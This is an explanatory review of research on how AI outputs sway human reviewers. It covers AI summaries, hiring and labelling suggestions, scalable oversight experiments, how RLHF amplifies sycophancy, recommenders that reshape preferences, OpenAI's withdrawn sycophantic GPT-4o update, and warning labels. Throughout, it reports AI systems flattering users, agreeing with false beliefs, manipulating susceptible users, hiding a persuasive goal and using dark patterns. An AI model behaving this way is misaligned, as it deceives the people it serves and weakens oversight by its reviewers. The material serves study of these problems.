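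Unfavourable summaries influenced ratings much more than favourable ones. According to the researchers' statistical model, an unfavourable summary that came first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a favourable one raised them by 0.3. Presumably the seller's description had already made people think well of the product, so ratings had little room to rise. A summary recommending refusal might likewise have more influence than one recommending approval, although nobody has tested this with caseworkers.

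Wang and colleagues also asked people to rank the sources by how helpful they had been. People ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but it had shifted their ratings more than the reviews in about 28 per cent. People seem to have underestimated the summary's influence, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a person could accurately rank a summary as less helpful than the reviews even if it swayed her more. In about two-thirds of cases, people ranked the source that had moved them more as the more helpful one.

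In the experiment, reviews could undo a summary's influence, but everyone had to read them. Outside the laboratory, people who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click the links below it, according to Pew research that Wang and colleagues cite. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Jarod Govers and colleagues, in which AI summaries led people to see polarised online discussions as balanced. Someone who read only such a summary would have no reason to doubt it.

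### Suggested decisions and suggested labels

Some systems go further and recommend a decision. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 500 people chose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, they chose mostly white candidates 49.3 per cent of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates, this rose to 90.4 per cent. When it favoured non-white candidates, people chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7 per cent of the time.

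The AI's influence was about equally strong whether or not its recommendations matched common stereotypes about who does which job, so people were not just using the AI as an excuse for prejudices they already had. The candidates were similarly qualified, which made it easy to follow a recommendation. As in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, the bias was visible only across many choices, so a recruiter who approves one shortlist at a time would miss it.

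Developers depend on people to label texts and images by category, and use the labels to train and test AI models. To save time, some developers now have a language model propose each label and ask a person to check it. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 people in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using tasks where more than one label could be reasonable. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and substantially changed which labels they chose.

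The researchers then used the assisted labels to grade language models, and the models' scores went up. Suppose unaided labellers would agree with a model on 70 out of 100 items, but labellers who see its suggestions agree on 85. The model appears 15 percentage points more accurate, although nothing about it has changed. The developer thinks people have checked the model, but the model's suggestions influenced the labels used to grade it.

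The effort required to object also affects what reviewers accept. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a labelling experiment with 2,784 people, in which Jacob Beck and colleagues required some participants to correct any error they flagged. Those participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions than the others. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

### What reviewers come to expect

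Reviewers adjust to a system's record. In Dratsch's experiment, ten correct suggestions came before the first wrong one, and in practice there may be hundreds. According to Hall, Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might not notice if an update made it worse.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare, even without misplaced trust. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage for tools. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when one bag in a hundred did. So a reviewer may catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves, though the total number of uncaught errors can still fall. If the same miss rates applied to AI review, a system that was wrong half the time would leave 35 uncaught errors in 1,000 cases,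 while one that was wrong 1 per cent of the time would leave three. But the reviewer would contribute less to safety and be less prepared for a case in which the system failed badly.

Trust can also raise a reviewer's confidence without another look at the evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they revised their assessments after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed their grade, some said the system had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. People's accounts of what influenced them can be wrong, but the trainees had little reason to invent such an unflattering answer.

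### Taking on the system's bias

In all these cases a reviewer might go back to her old standards once the AI system was gone. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) tested whether people absorb an AI's bias, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. One set of experiments had three stages:

1. People saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more happy or more sad on average. The groups were evenly balanced, but people answered "sad" about 53 per cent of the time.
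2. The researchers trained an AI model on those answers. It exaggerated the slight bias and answered "sad" about 65 per cent of the time.
3. New participants gave their own answer to each group of faces, then saw the model's answer and could change theirs. Over the session, the share of "sad" among their own first answers rose from about 50 to about 56 per cent.

People gave those first answers before seeing the model's answers about the same faces, so their own judgement had shifted and they were not simply deferring to the model. Other participants, who saw people's answers instead of the model's, did not become significantly more biased, partly because the people's answers were less biased than the model's.

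Participants also underestimated how much a biased model had influenced them. In a similar task about moving dots, working with an accurate model made people more accurate, so a reviewer who spends a year with an excellent system may become a better judge.

Six percentage points is a modest shift, and it happened within one session on a task where the right answer was hard to see. But the bias can persist after people stop using the AI system, at least briefly. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify simulated medical images with help from a biased AI, and the participants kept making its errors after that help was withdrawn. An office that asks its caseworker to decide before she sees the system's recommendation would therefore protect her from that day's recommendation, but not from any bias she had absorbed from earlier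 ones.

### Checking answers one could not have given

Reviewers increasingly have to check AI output on subjects where the AI has more expertise than they do. Researchers call work on how to do this scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on simple methods, using hard two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

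In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot and then revised their answers. Everyone knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. People were correct 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after the discussion. The chatbot alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

Half of the participants had first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In an unplanned analysis, however, they did better than the others when the chatbot's own answer was wrong. People who overcame a wrong answer had often caught the chatbot contradicting itself.

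The second experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. It paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they took these steps:

1. They stated how likely each answer was.
2. They read an AI system's answer and its reasoning, and stated the probabilities again. Half of them also received the AI's suggestions about what to check.
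3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

The group with suggestions was correct 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the AI. After researching, people had become more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right.

The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias* quotes some of their comments, which suggest how this happened. One person, who had found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Experts later judged that, on the questions the AI got wrong, only 39 per cent of its suggestions would have steered a non-expert towards the right answer.

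It can be sensible to become more confident after finding no objection. Suppose a reviewer knows that the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, and that 20 minutes of research turns up an objection to 40 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If she finds none, the probability that the answer is right rises to

0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 82 per cent

If she does find an objection, the probability falls to about 43 per cent. Across all the wrong answers, her confidence would average 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 43 ≈ 66 per cent, below the 75 per cent she started with. A reviewer who interprets her research correctly should therefore become less confident in wrong answers on average, even if she misses most of the errors, whereas Recchia's participants became more confident in wrong answers.

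Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but the most accessible web pages may also be misleading on the questions that the AI got wrong. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a large group who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer. The group they had contained only ten people and was not part of the randomised comparison.

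The experiments also used old AI models: the first used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the second a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far more accurate, so a reviewer today would see fewer wrong answers, but probably also fewer of the contradictions that helped people catch them. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a reviewer would be wrong now. They are better evidence that extra time, decent pay and internet access are not enough to make someone an independent check on an answer she has already read.

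### Why adding reviewers may not help

An organisation worried about one reviewer's attention might add more reviewers. Suppose three reviewers work independently and each catches 60 per cent of flaws. The probability that all three miss a given flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they catch 93.6 per cent.

Now suppose that all three read the same AI summary, and that in 30 per cent of cases it draws all of them away from the flaw. They catch nothing in those cases and perform as before in the rest. If *s* is the share of cases in which the summary misleads everyone, *p* is each reviewer's chance of catching a flaw otherwise and *n* is the number of reviewers, the share of flaws they catch is

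(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

| Reviewers | Independent | Same misleading summary in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 65.5% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 69.99% |

Adding reviewers cannot raise the second figure above 70 per cent. The reviewers would also all agree whenever the summary had misled them, and a manager could easily take their agreement as a sign that the output was sound.

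The 30 per cent is invented, and the ceiling is fixed only if a misleading summary fools every reviewer. If each reviewer still had a 20 per cent chance of catching the flaw when the summary was misleading, three reviewers would catch about 80 per cent of flaws overall, and adding more would continue to help. The radiology results suggest that this second assumption is more realistic, since Taib's readers still found 39 per cent of the cancers that the AI missed.

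Even under the harsher assumption, keeping the summary from one of the three reviewers helps a great deal. She catches 60 per cent of flaws whether or not the summary misleads the other two, so the three together catch 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 93.6 ≈ 83.5 per cent. If all three read the summary, the organisation would have to make it less misleading to do as well.

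## Training on human approval

When a misleading summary fools a reviewer, the effect can extend beyond that one case. Developers use people's judgements of AI output to train later models, so whatever swayed the reviewers can become part of how a model writes, even if nobody intends it. For example, if people slightly prefer confident summaries, training on their preferences will produce more confident summaries, whether or not they are more accurate.

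### How a preference becomes a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. **Comparison.** A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.
2. **Reward model.** Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a single number, the reward.
3. **Training.** They adjust the original model so that its answers get higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

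Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the rewards of two answers, rA and rB, into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win 50 per cent of comparisons. If the answers are equally good but A's style adds 0.3 to how good people think it is, A will win 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) ≈ 57.4 per cent. To predict this rate correctly, the reward model has to add 0.3 to A's reward for its style, exactly as it would for an equally popular improvement in content. The model learns only which answer won, not why. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), such models therefore tend to rely on surface features such as politeness and detail.

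The person making the comparisons is unlikely to notice that she favours one style. Among 100 pairs of equally good answers, she would pick that style about 57 times instead of 50, and detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 350 pairs.

Training can turn this slight preference into a habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about ideal training, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward). The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If a model used the style in half of its answers before training, and the style has nothing to do with quality, it will use it afterwards in:

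- 57 per cent of answers if β is 1
- 82 per cent if β is 5
- 95 per cent if β is 10.

Real training only approximates this formula, but a mild preference among raters can clearly become a near-universal feature of the model.

### What wins votes

The invented figure of 0.3 is realistic. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much style contributed to votes on a website where visitors asked questions and voted on answers from two anonymous models. An answer with one standard deviation more list items than its rival gained 0.294 in the formula, enough to win about 57 per cent of votes against an equally rated model (confidence interval 53 to 62 per cent). The longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes in which people chose a winner, although some presumably won because they were better.

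Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on a French government website that compares models in the same way. After they accounted for which model wrote each answer and for other formatting, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19 per cent higher odds of winning. When they also accounted for length and vocabulary, the increase fell to 11 per cent, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of votes.

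These correlations do not show that people were wrong, because bold text can make an answer easier to use and a longer answer may be more complete. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the influence of presentation from the ranking of models, the ranking did not agree any better with tests of what the models could do. To separate bias from quality, researchers would have to vary the presentation while keeping the content the same.

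Earlier research found that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. A recent paper, *RSI Arena*, compares the two. Ten AI agents each trained a model, then received the votes on its answers and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models then did better with voters against a reference model made by Nvidia, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, and the models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on the tests. One model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests.

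But the agents could also use other training data, and no agent trained for three more days without the votes, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed. The extra approval may also have been deserved. The model that gained most had been giving very short answers, typically 61 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and its new answers were typically 508 tokens long. Many people would find the longer answers more useful.

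### Recommenders that change what people want

Researchers worried about a similar problem in recommender systems before chatbots became common. A system rewarded for clicks can increase them by finding what a user wants, or by changing what she wants into something easier to supply. Suppose a video site has a few dozen good films about gardening and an endless stock of celebrity gossip. A gardener who develops a taste for gossip will click more, so a system trained to maximise clicks over several months is rewarded for encouraging that taste. It can learn to do this without a concept of taste, using only data in which showing gossip early led to more clicks later.

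Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that developers estimate such changes before releasing a system:

1. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it infers each user's preferences over time and predicts the next choice.
2. They use it to simulate how those preferences would develop under the new recommender.
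3. They compare the result with a baseline, meaning a course of preferences that they consider safe.
4. They penalise the recommender for showing items that appeal to users as they have become but would not have appealed to them under the baseline.

The researchers used two baselines. One was the user's initial preferences, and the other was the preferences she would have developed if the system had shown her items at random. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how much the users valued what they chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

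| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained for immediate engagement | Trained for long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-term engagement did best by the usual measure, but it did so by changing users' preferences so that they liked things they would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this change but reduced engagement somewhat. It also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model of users instead of the true one.

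The simulation shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show that real recommenders behave this way. Carroll and colleagues made users with certain preferences more predictable, which created an incentive for the system to shift users towards those preferences. The penalised system's good scores on the last two rows are unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to do well on those measures. Real people's preferences change for many more reasons than those of simulated users, and nobody can observe those preferences directly to check the estimates.

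### Why the baseline is a value judgement

Neither baseline is neutral. If a developer uses initial preferences as the baseline, a listener who learns to enjoy jazz counts as harmed. Random recommendations allow for change, but their effect on someone depends on what is in the catalogue.

The same difficulty would arise if the benefits office wanted to know whether a year with the AI system had distorted the caseworker's standards. If the office compares her current standards with those she had on the first day, everything she has learned since counts as distortion. If it compares them with the standards of a colleague who worked without the system, anything useful the system taught her counts as distortion. It could use an appeal tribunal's standards instead, but that assumes the tribunal is right.

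*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard methods assume one fixed reward function, a measure of how good each action is in each situation. In the paper's model, the reward also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now rates being shown them at −100. As a believer he would rate it at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories three times in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up his ratings as they come in will convert him. What counts as the best behaviour depends on whose ratings the developer uses:

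| Whose ratings count | Best behaviour towards Bob | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him | Later approval outweighs his original objection |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even if there is time for only one step | His original objection counts for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone | If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one even if he changed his mind |
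| Every possible Bob's, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Leave him alone | This often rules out doing anything at all |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was too cautious to be much use. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence most people would welcome. For example, the system might enrol Bob in a statistics course that he dreads but would later be glad to have taken. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so someone has to decide which changes of mind are legitimate.

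They liken standard RLHF to using Bob's ratings at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer flatters a rater, sounds authoritative or leaves out an awkward fact, it can change the judgement that determines its reward. The independence assumption therefore fails within the training process. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found in simulations that models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only a small minority of users were susceptible.

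### When agreement earns the reward

The best-documented result of training on approval is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when the user is wrong. Agreement can raise an answer's reward, as the style worth 0.3 does. Shapira and colleagues show that light training on approval will increase agreement with a false belief if answers that agree with the belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

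To see how often this happens, they took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or an objection. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to select the best of several replies to those prompts, the selected reply agreed with the mistake more often as the number of replies increased. For the other prompts, increasing the number of replies led to more corrections. So optimising for approval does not always make a model more sycophantic, and on most of the prompts tested it would have made the model less so.

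Raters might favour agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, people who rate answers to their own questions should reward agreement more than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but it would apply directly to a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

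In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it made the model too sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

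OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company released it anyway because users' feedback was positive. That feedback could not show whether the testers were right, because a model that has learned to please people will score well when users are asked whether they like it.

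### People rate the flattering answer higher

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people and whether they like it. They first gave 11 AI models thousands of requests for advice and statements about questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49 per cent more often than people did. Given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

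In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that questioned it. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, the researchers told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

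Many participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", apparently mistaking its agreement for an impartial assessment. If they had been raters, their votes would have trained a reward model to give higher scores to the answers that had made them more sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but their results provide the human evidence that Shapira's argument lacked.

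The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. One chatbot endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the experiment with real conflicts, some participants may also have been right, and nobody heard the other side. The other two experiments avoid this second problem because they used imagined conflicts in which a large group of outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects in those experiments were larger. Cheng and colleagues suggest remedies including audits before release and cues that alert users to sycophancy.

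### Warmth and accuracy

A developer might hope to give a model the pleasant manner people like without changing the content of its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with five language models in the Nature paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while preserving their meaning and accuracy, then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.

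The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. Training some of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies had no such effect, so the training procedure itself did not cause the errors. All the warm models except one small one did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

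Ibrahim and colleagues did not use human ratings or a reward model, so their experiment did not test RLHF. It shows that training a model to adopt a style can change what it tells people, perhaps because warmth and agreement often go together in human writing. The example in which the style was worth 0.3 is therefore too optimistic, because it assumed that the style did not affect quality. If people prefer warm answers and warmth leads to errors, training on their votes could lower accuracy even if no rater ever preferred a wrong answer to a right one. More careful training might avoid this, for instance by including examples of people who disagree kindly.

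### How far current methods remove the problem

Developers now rely on more than people's votes. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, describes training data in which people, other language models or automatic checks for correctness rank the responses. Developers also write principles for a model's behaviour and have AI models grade answers against them.

Automatic checks do the most to remove human taste from training. A program passes or fails its tests however pleasantly the model describes it. But many requests have no such check. Huang and colleagues sorted their visitors' questions by type and found that 28 per cent were mathematics, coding and reasoning puzzles, while 45 per cent were requests for analysis, explanations and advice. Tests also check only the program, not the model's summary of it, which may be all a busy reviewer reads.

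AI graders never rate answers to their own questions, so they may avoid one source of agreement bias, but their ratings still seem to reflect human taste. In *RSI Arena*, a chat test graded by an AI model ranked the ten models almost exactly as human voters did (a correlation of 0.95), whereas competition mathematics ranked them quite differently. The AI grader and the voters may both have recognised good answers, but they may also have liked the same style. If a grader shares people's preferences, using it in their place makes ratings cheaper but no more independent.

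Written principles let outsiders see what a developer wants, but someone still has to choose them and check that the model follows them. OpenAI had already published principles discouraging sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

Another approach is to measure the unwanted feature and subtract its effect, as *RSI Arena* did for length and formatting. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, set just high enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. Agreement is harder for software to recognise than list items are to count, because users often only imply what they believe and a reply can endorse a belief by what it omits. Applying the penalty also requires knowing that the belief is false, which is difficult on the questions where a rater would be misled.

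Human taste still affects the model at several points. OpenAI said in 2025 that it combined rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its principles and whether users liked the answer. Someone has to decide how much each reward counts. Experienced staff also talked to the model before a release to see how it felt to use, which OpenAI said involved "judgment and taste". After the withdrawal, the company promised to give these impressions more weight and to block a release because of them even if users liked the model.

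That would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update. It also makes the company more dependent on a small group of testers who spend much of their workday reading its models' answers. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who worked with a biased model for a single session began to share its bias. If the same happens to testers, a fault that developed gradually over many versions might not feel off to them.

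## Warnings, labels and legal duties to stay aware

Developers who cannot keep unwanted influence out of a model can still warn the people who use it. Warnings take little effort to add and leave people free to decide, so they appeal to lawmakers. But the warnings described so far have a poor record. Telling writers that an autocomplete was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions, "Sponsored" labels had an uncertain effect on which books people chose, and disclosing a default barely weakened its effect. Several experiments published since June 2026 tested other warnings, some of which worked.

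### Noticing, resisting and correcting

A warning might help someone notice an influence, resist it or correct for it afterwards. Suppose the benefits office adds a warning above each summary that the system tends to overstate the grounds for refusal. The caseworker notices the influence if she realises that a summary is pushing her towards refusal. She resists it if the summary moves her less than it would have without the warning. She corrects for it if she has already leaned towards refusal but then works out what she would otherwise have thought and decides on that basis.

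Researchers measure whether people notice an influence by asking them, and whether people resist it by comparing the decisions of those who did and did not get a warning. Correcting for the influence is harder than noticing or resisting it, because people have to know both its direction and its size. Suppose AI summaries lead caseworkers to refuse 70 of every 100 borderline claims instead of 50. Caseworkers who think the effect is twice as large will refuse 40 fewer and end up at 30, which is as far from 50 as 70 was.

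Much of the hope for warnings comes from the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. They argued that people learn over a lifetime how others try to persuade them, and that they interpret a message differently once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment on a coat until she remembers that the assistant earns commission, and then treat the compliment as a sales tactic rather than as evidence about the coat. Researchers who study AI have used the model to predict that people who recognise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them will resist it.

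### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict from their own life with a sycophantic chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others had a banner above the conversation throughout, with one of three messages:

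- **AI label:** The chatbot is an AI, not a human.
- **Sycophancy warning:** The chatbot is an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Warning with harms:** The same, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people felt just as well understood by the chatbot. None of the labels significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

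Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence, but the two kinds of effect were similar in size. The longer warning lowered ratings of objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, though only the first effect was statistically significant. The researchers had also decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15, which they could do in just one of the four comparisons for the two sycophancy warnings.

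Even so, the warnings probably did not help much. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiment on real conflicts, the sycophantic chatbot left people feeling about one point more in the right than the critical chatbot did. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, that difference is a *d* of about 0.67. The best estimate of the longer warning's benefit is about an eighth of that, and its largest plausible benefit, 0.20, is less than a third. Both fractions could be somewhat higher, because part of the one-point difference came from the critical chatbot's effect.

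The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change. People may also accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass that fits the first suggestion. People played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Some knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played, but they still felt better about themselves and rated their own performance higher than people who got neutral feedback.

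### Advice that people knew was tailored to them

People can also notice influence without a label. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with a chatbot and then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. They assigned the chatbot one of the six possible orders in rotation and told it to present that order as its own judgement. For half of the participants, the chatbot also tied its arguments to their job, income, household and values.

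This tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent, and moved people's rankings further towards the chatbot's. On seven-point scales, they rated the advice as much more tailored to their situation (5.57 compared with 3.39) and said that the chatbot had influenced them more (5.20 compared with 4.46). But they did not trust the chatbot detectably more or less, or think its advice any more correct. Tailoring also did not increase the change in how likely they said they were to invest in the chatbot's top-ranked company, so it may have reordered close preferences without changing what people thought of each company.

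Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it. That seems right, but the experiment does not show that recognition was useless. It had no comparison group of people who received the tailored arguments but could not notice the tailoring, and who might have moved even further. Participants also answered the question about influence after ranking the companies again, so they may have inferred the answer from having changed their minds.

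The participants also had little reason to resist. They could tell that the chatbot was using their personal details, but they did not know that the researchers had assigned its opinion in advance.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label that identifies a chatbot as AI with a disclosure of its purpose. They recruited 1,500 British adults and gave each of them one of 60 policy issues:

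1. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100.
2. They exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy. Its instructions were to persuade them with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal.
3. They rated their support again.

One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner during it. A third saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The researchers did not tell the chatbot which group a participant was in, so it behaved the same way in all three.

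| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed even though 97.8 per cent of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. It gave them no new information. In every group, including those shown no label, at least 98 per cent of people said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30 per cent of those shown no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

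The instructions roughly halved the shift. People who read them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They also stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than the group with no label. All three groups had been told the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so a vague hint about its purpose was evidently not enough to produce the same resistance.

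Part of the reduction could be pretence, since people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their minds may report a smaller change to avoid looking gullible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which people were fairly easy to persuade. They tested the disclosure only once per person, and its effect might fade as people get used to such notices.

A much less specific warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot about politics, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Reading it reduced the change in participants' opinions by 48 per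 cent (confidence interval 37 to 60) and did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally.

The reduction was modest in absolute terms, at 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. The percentage reduction may still understate how much the warning protected people. The chatbot usually argued against a participant's starting opinion, so some of the change was probably not persuasion but regression to the mean, which a warning cannot prevent.

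In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The first experiment measured outcomes partly by asking participants which of two charities should receive a $100 donation, so it is harder to attribute the whole effect to people protecting their image in a survey.

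### Alerts during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that appear at the moment of influence. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot used a dark pattern, a technique that steers users in ways that may conflict with their interests. For example, it flattered the user, claimed to have human memories, and described one hotel warmly and the alternative in a single flat sentence.

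A separate AI model monitored the conversation. When it detected a dark pattern, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected technique and asked the user a question about it. One group could dismiss the alert, while another had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups had no alerts but read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also practised writing a manipulative message.

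| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 63.0% |

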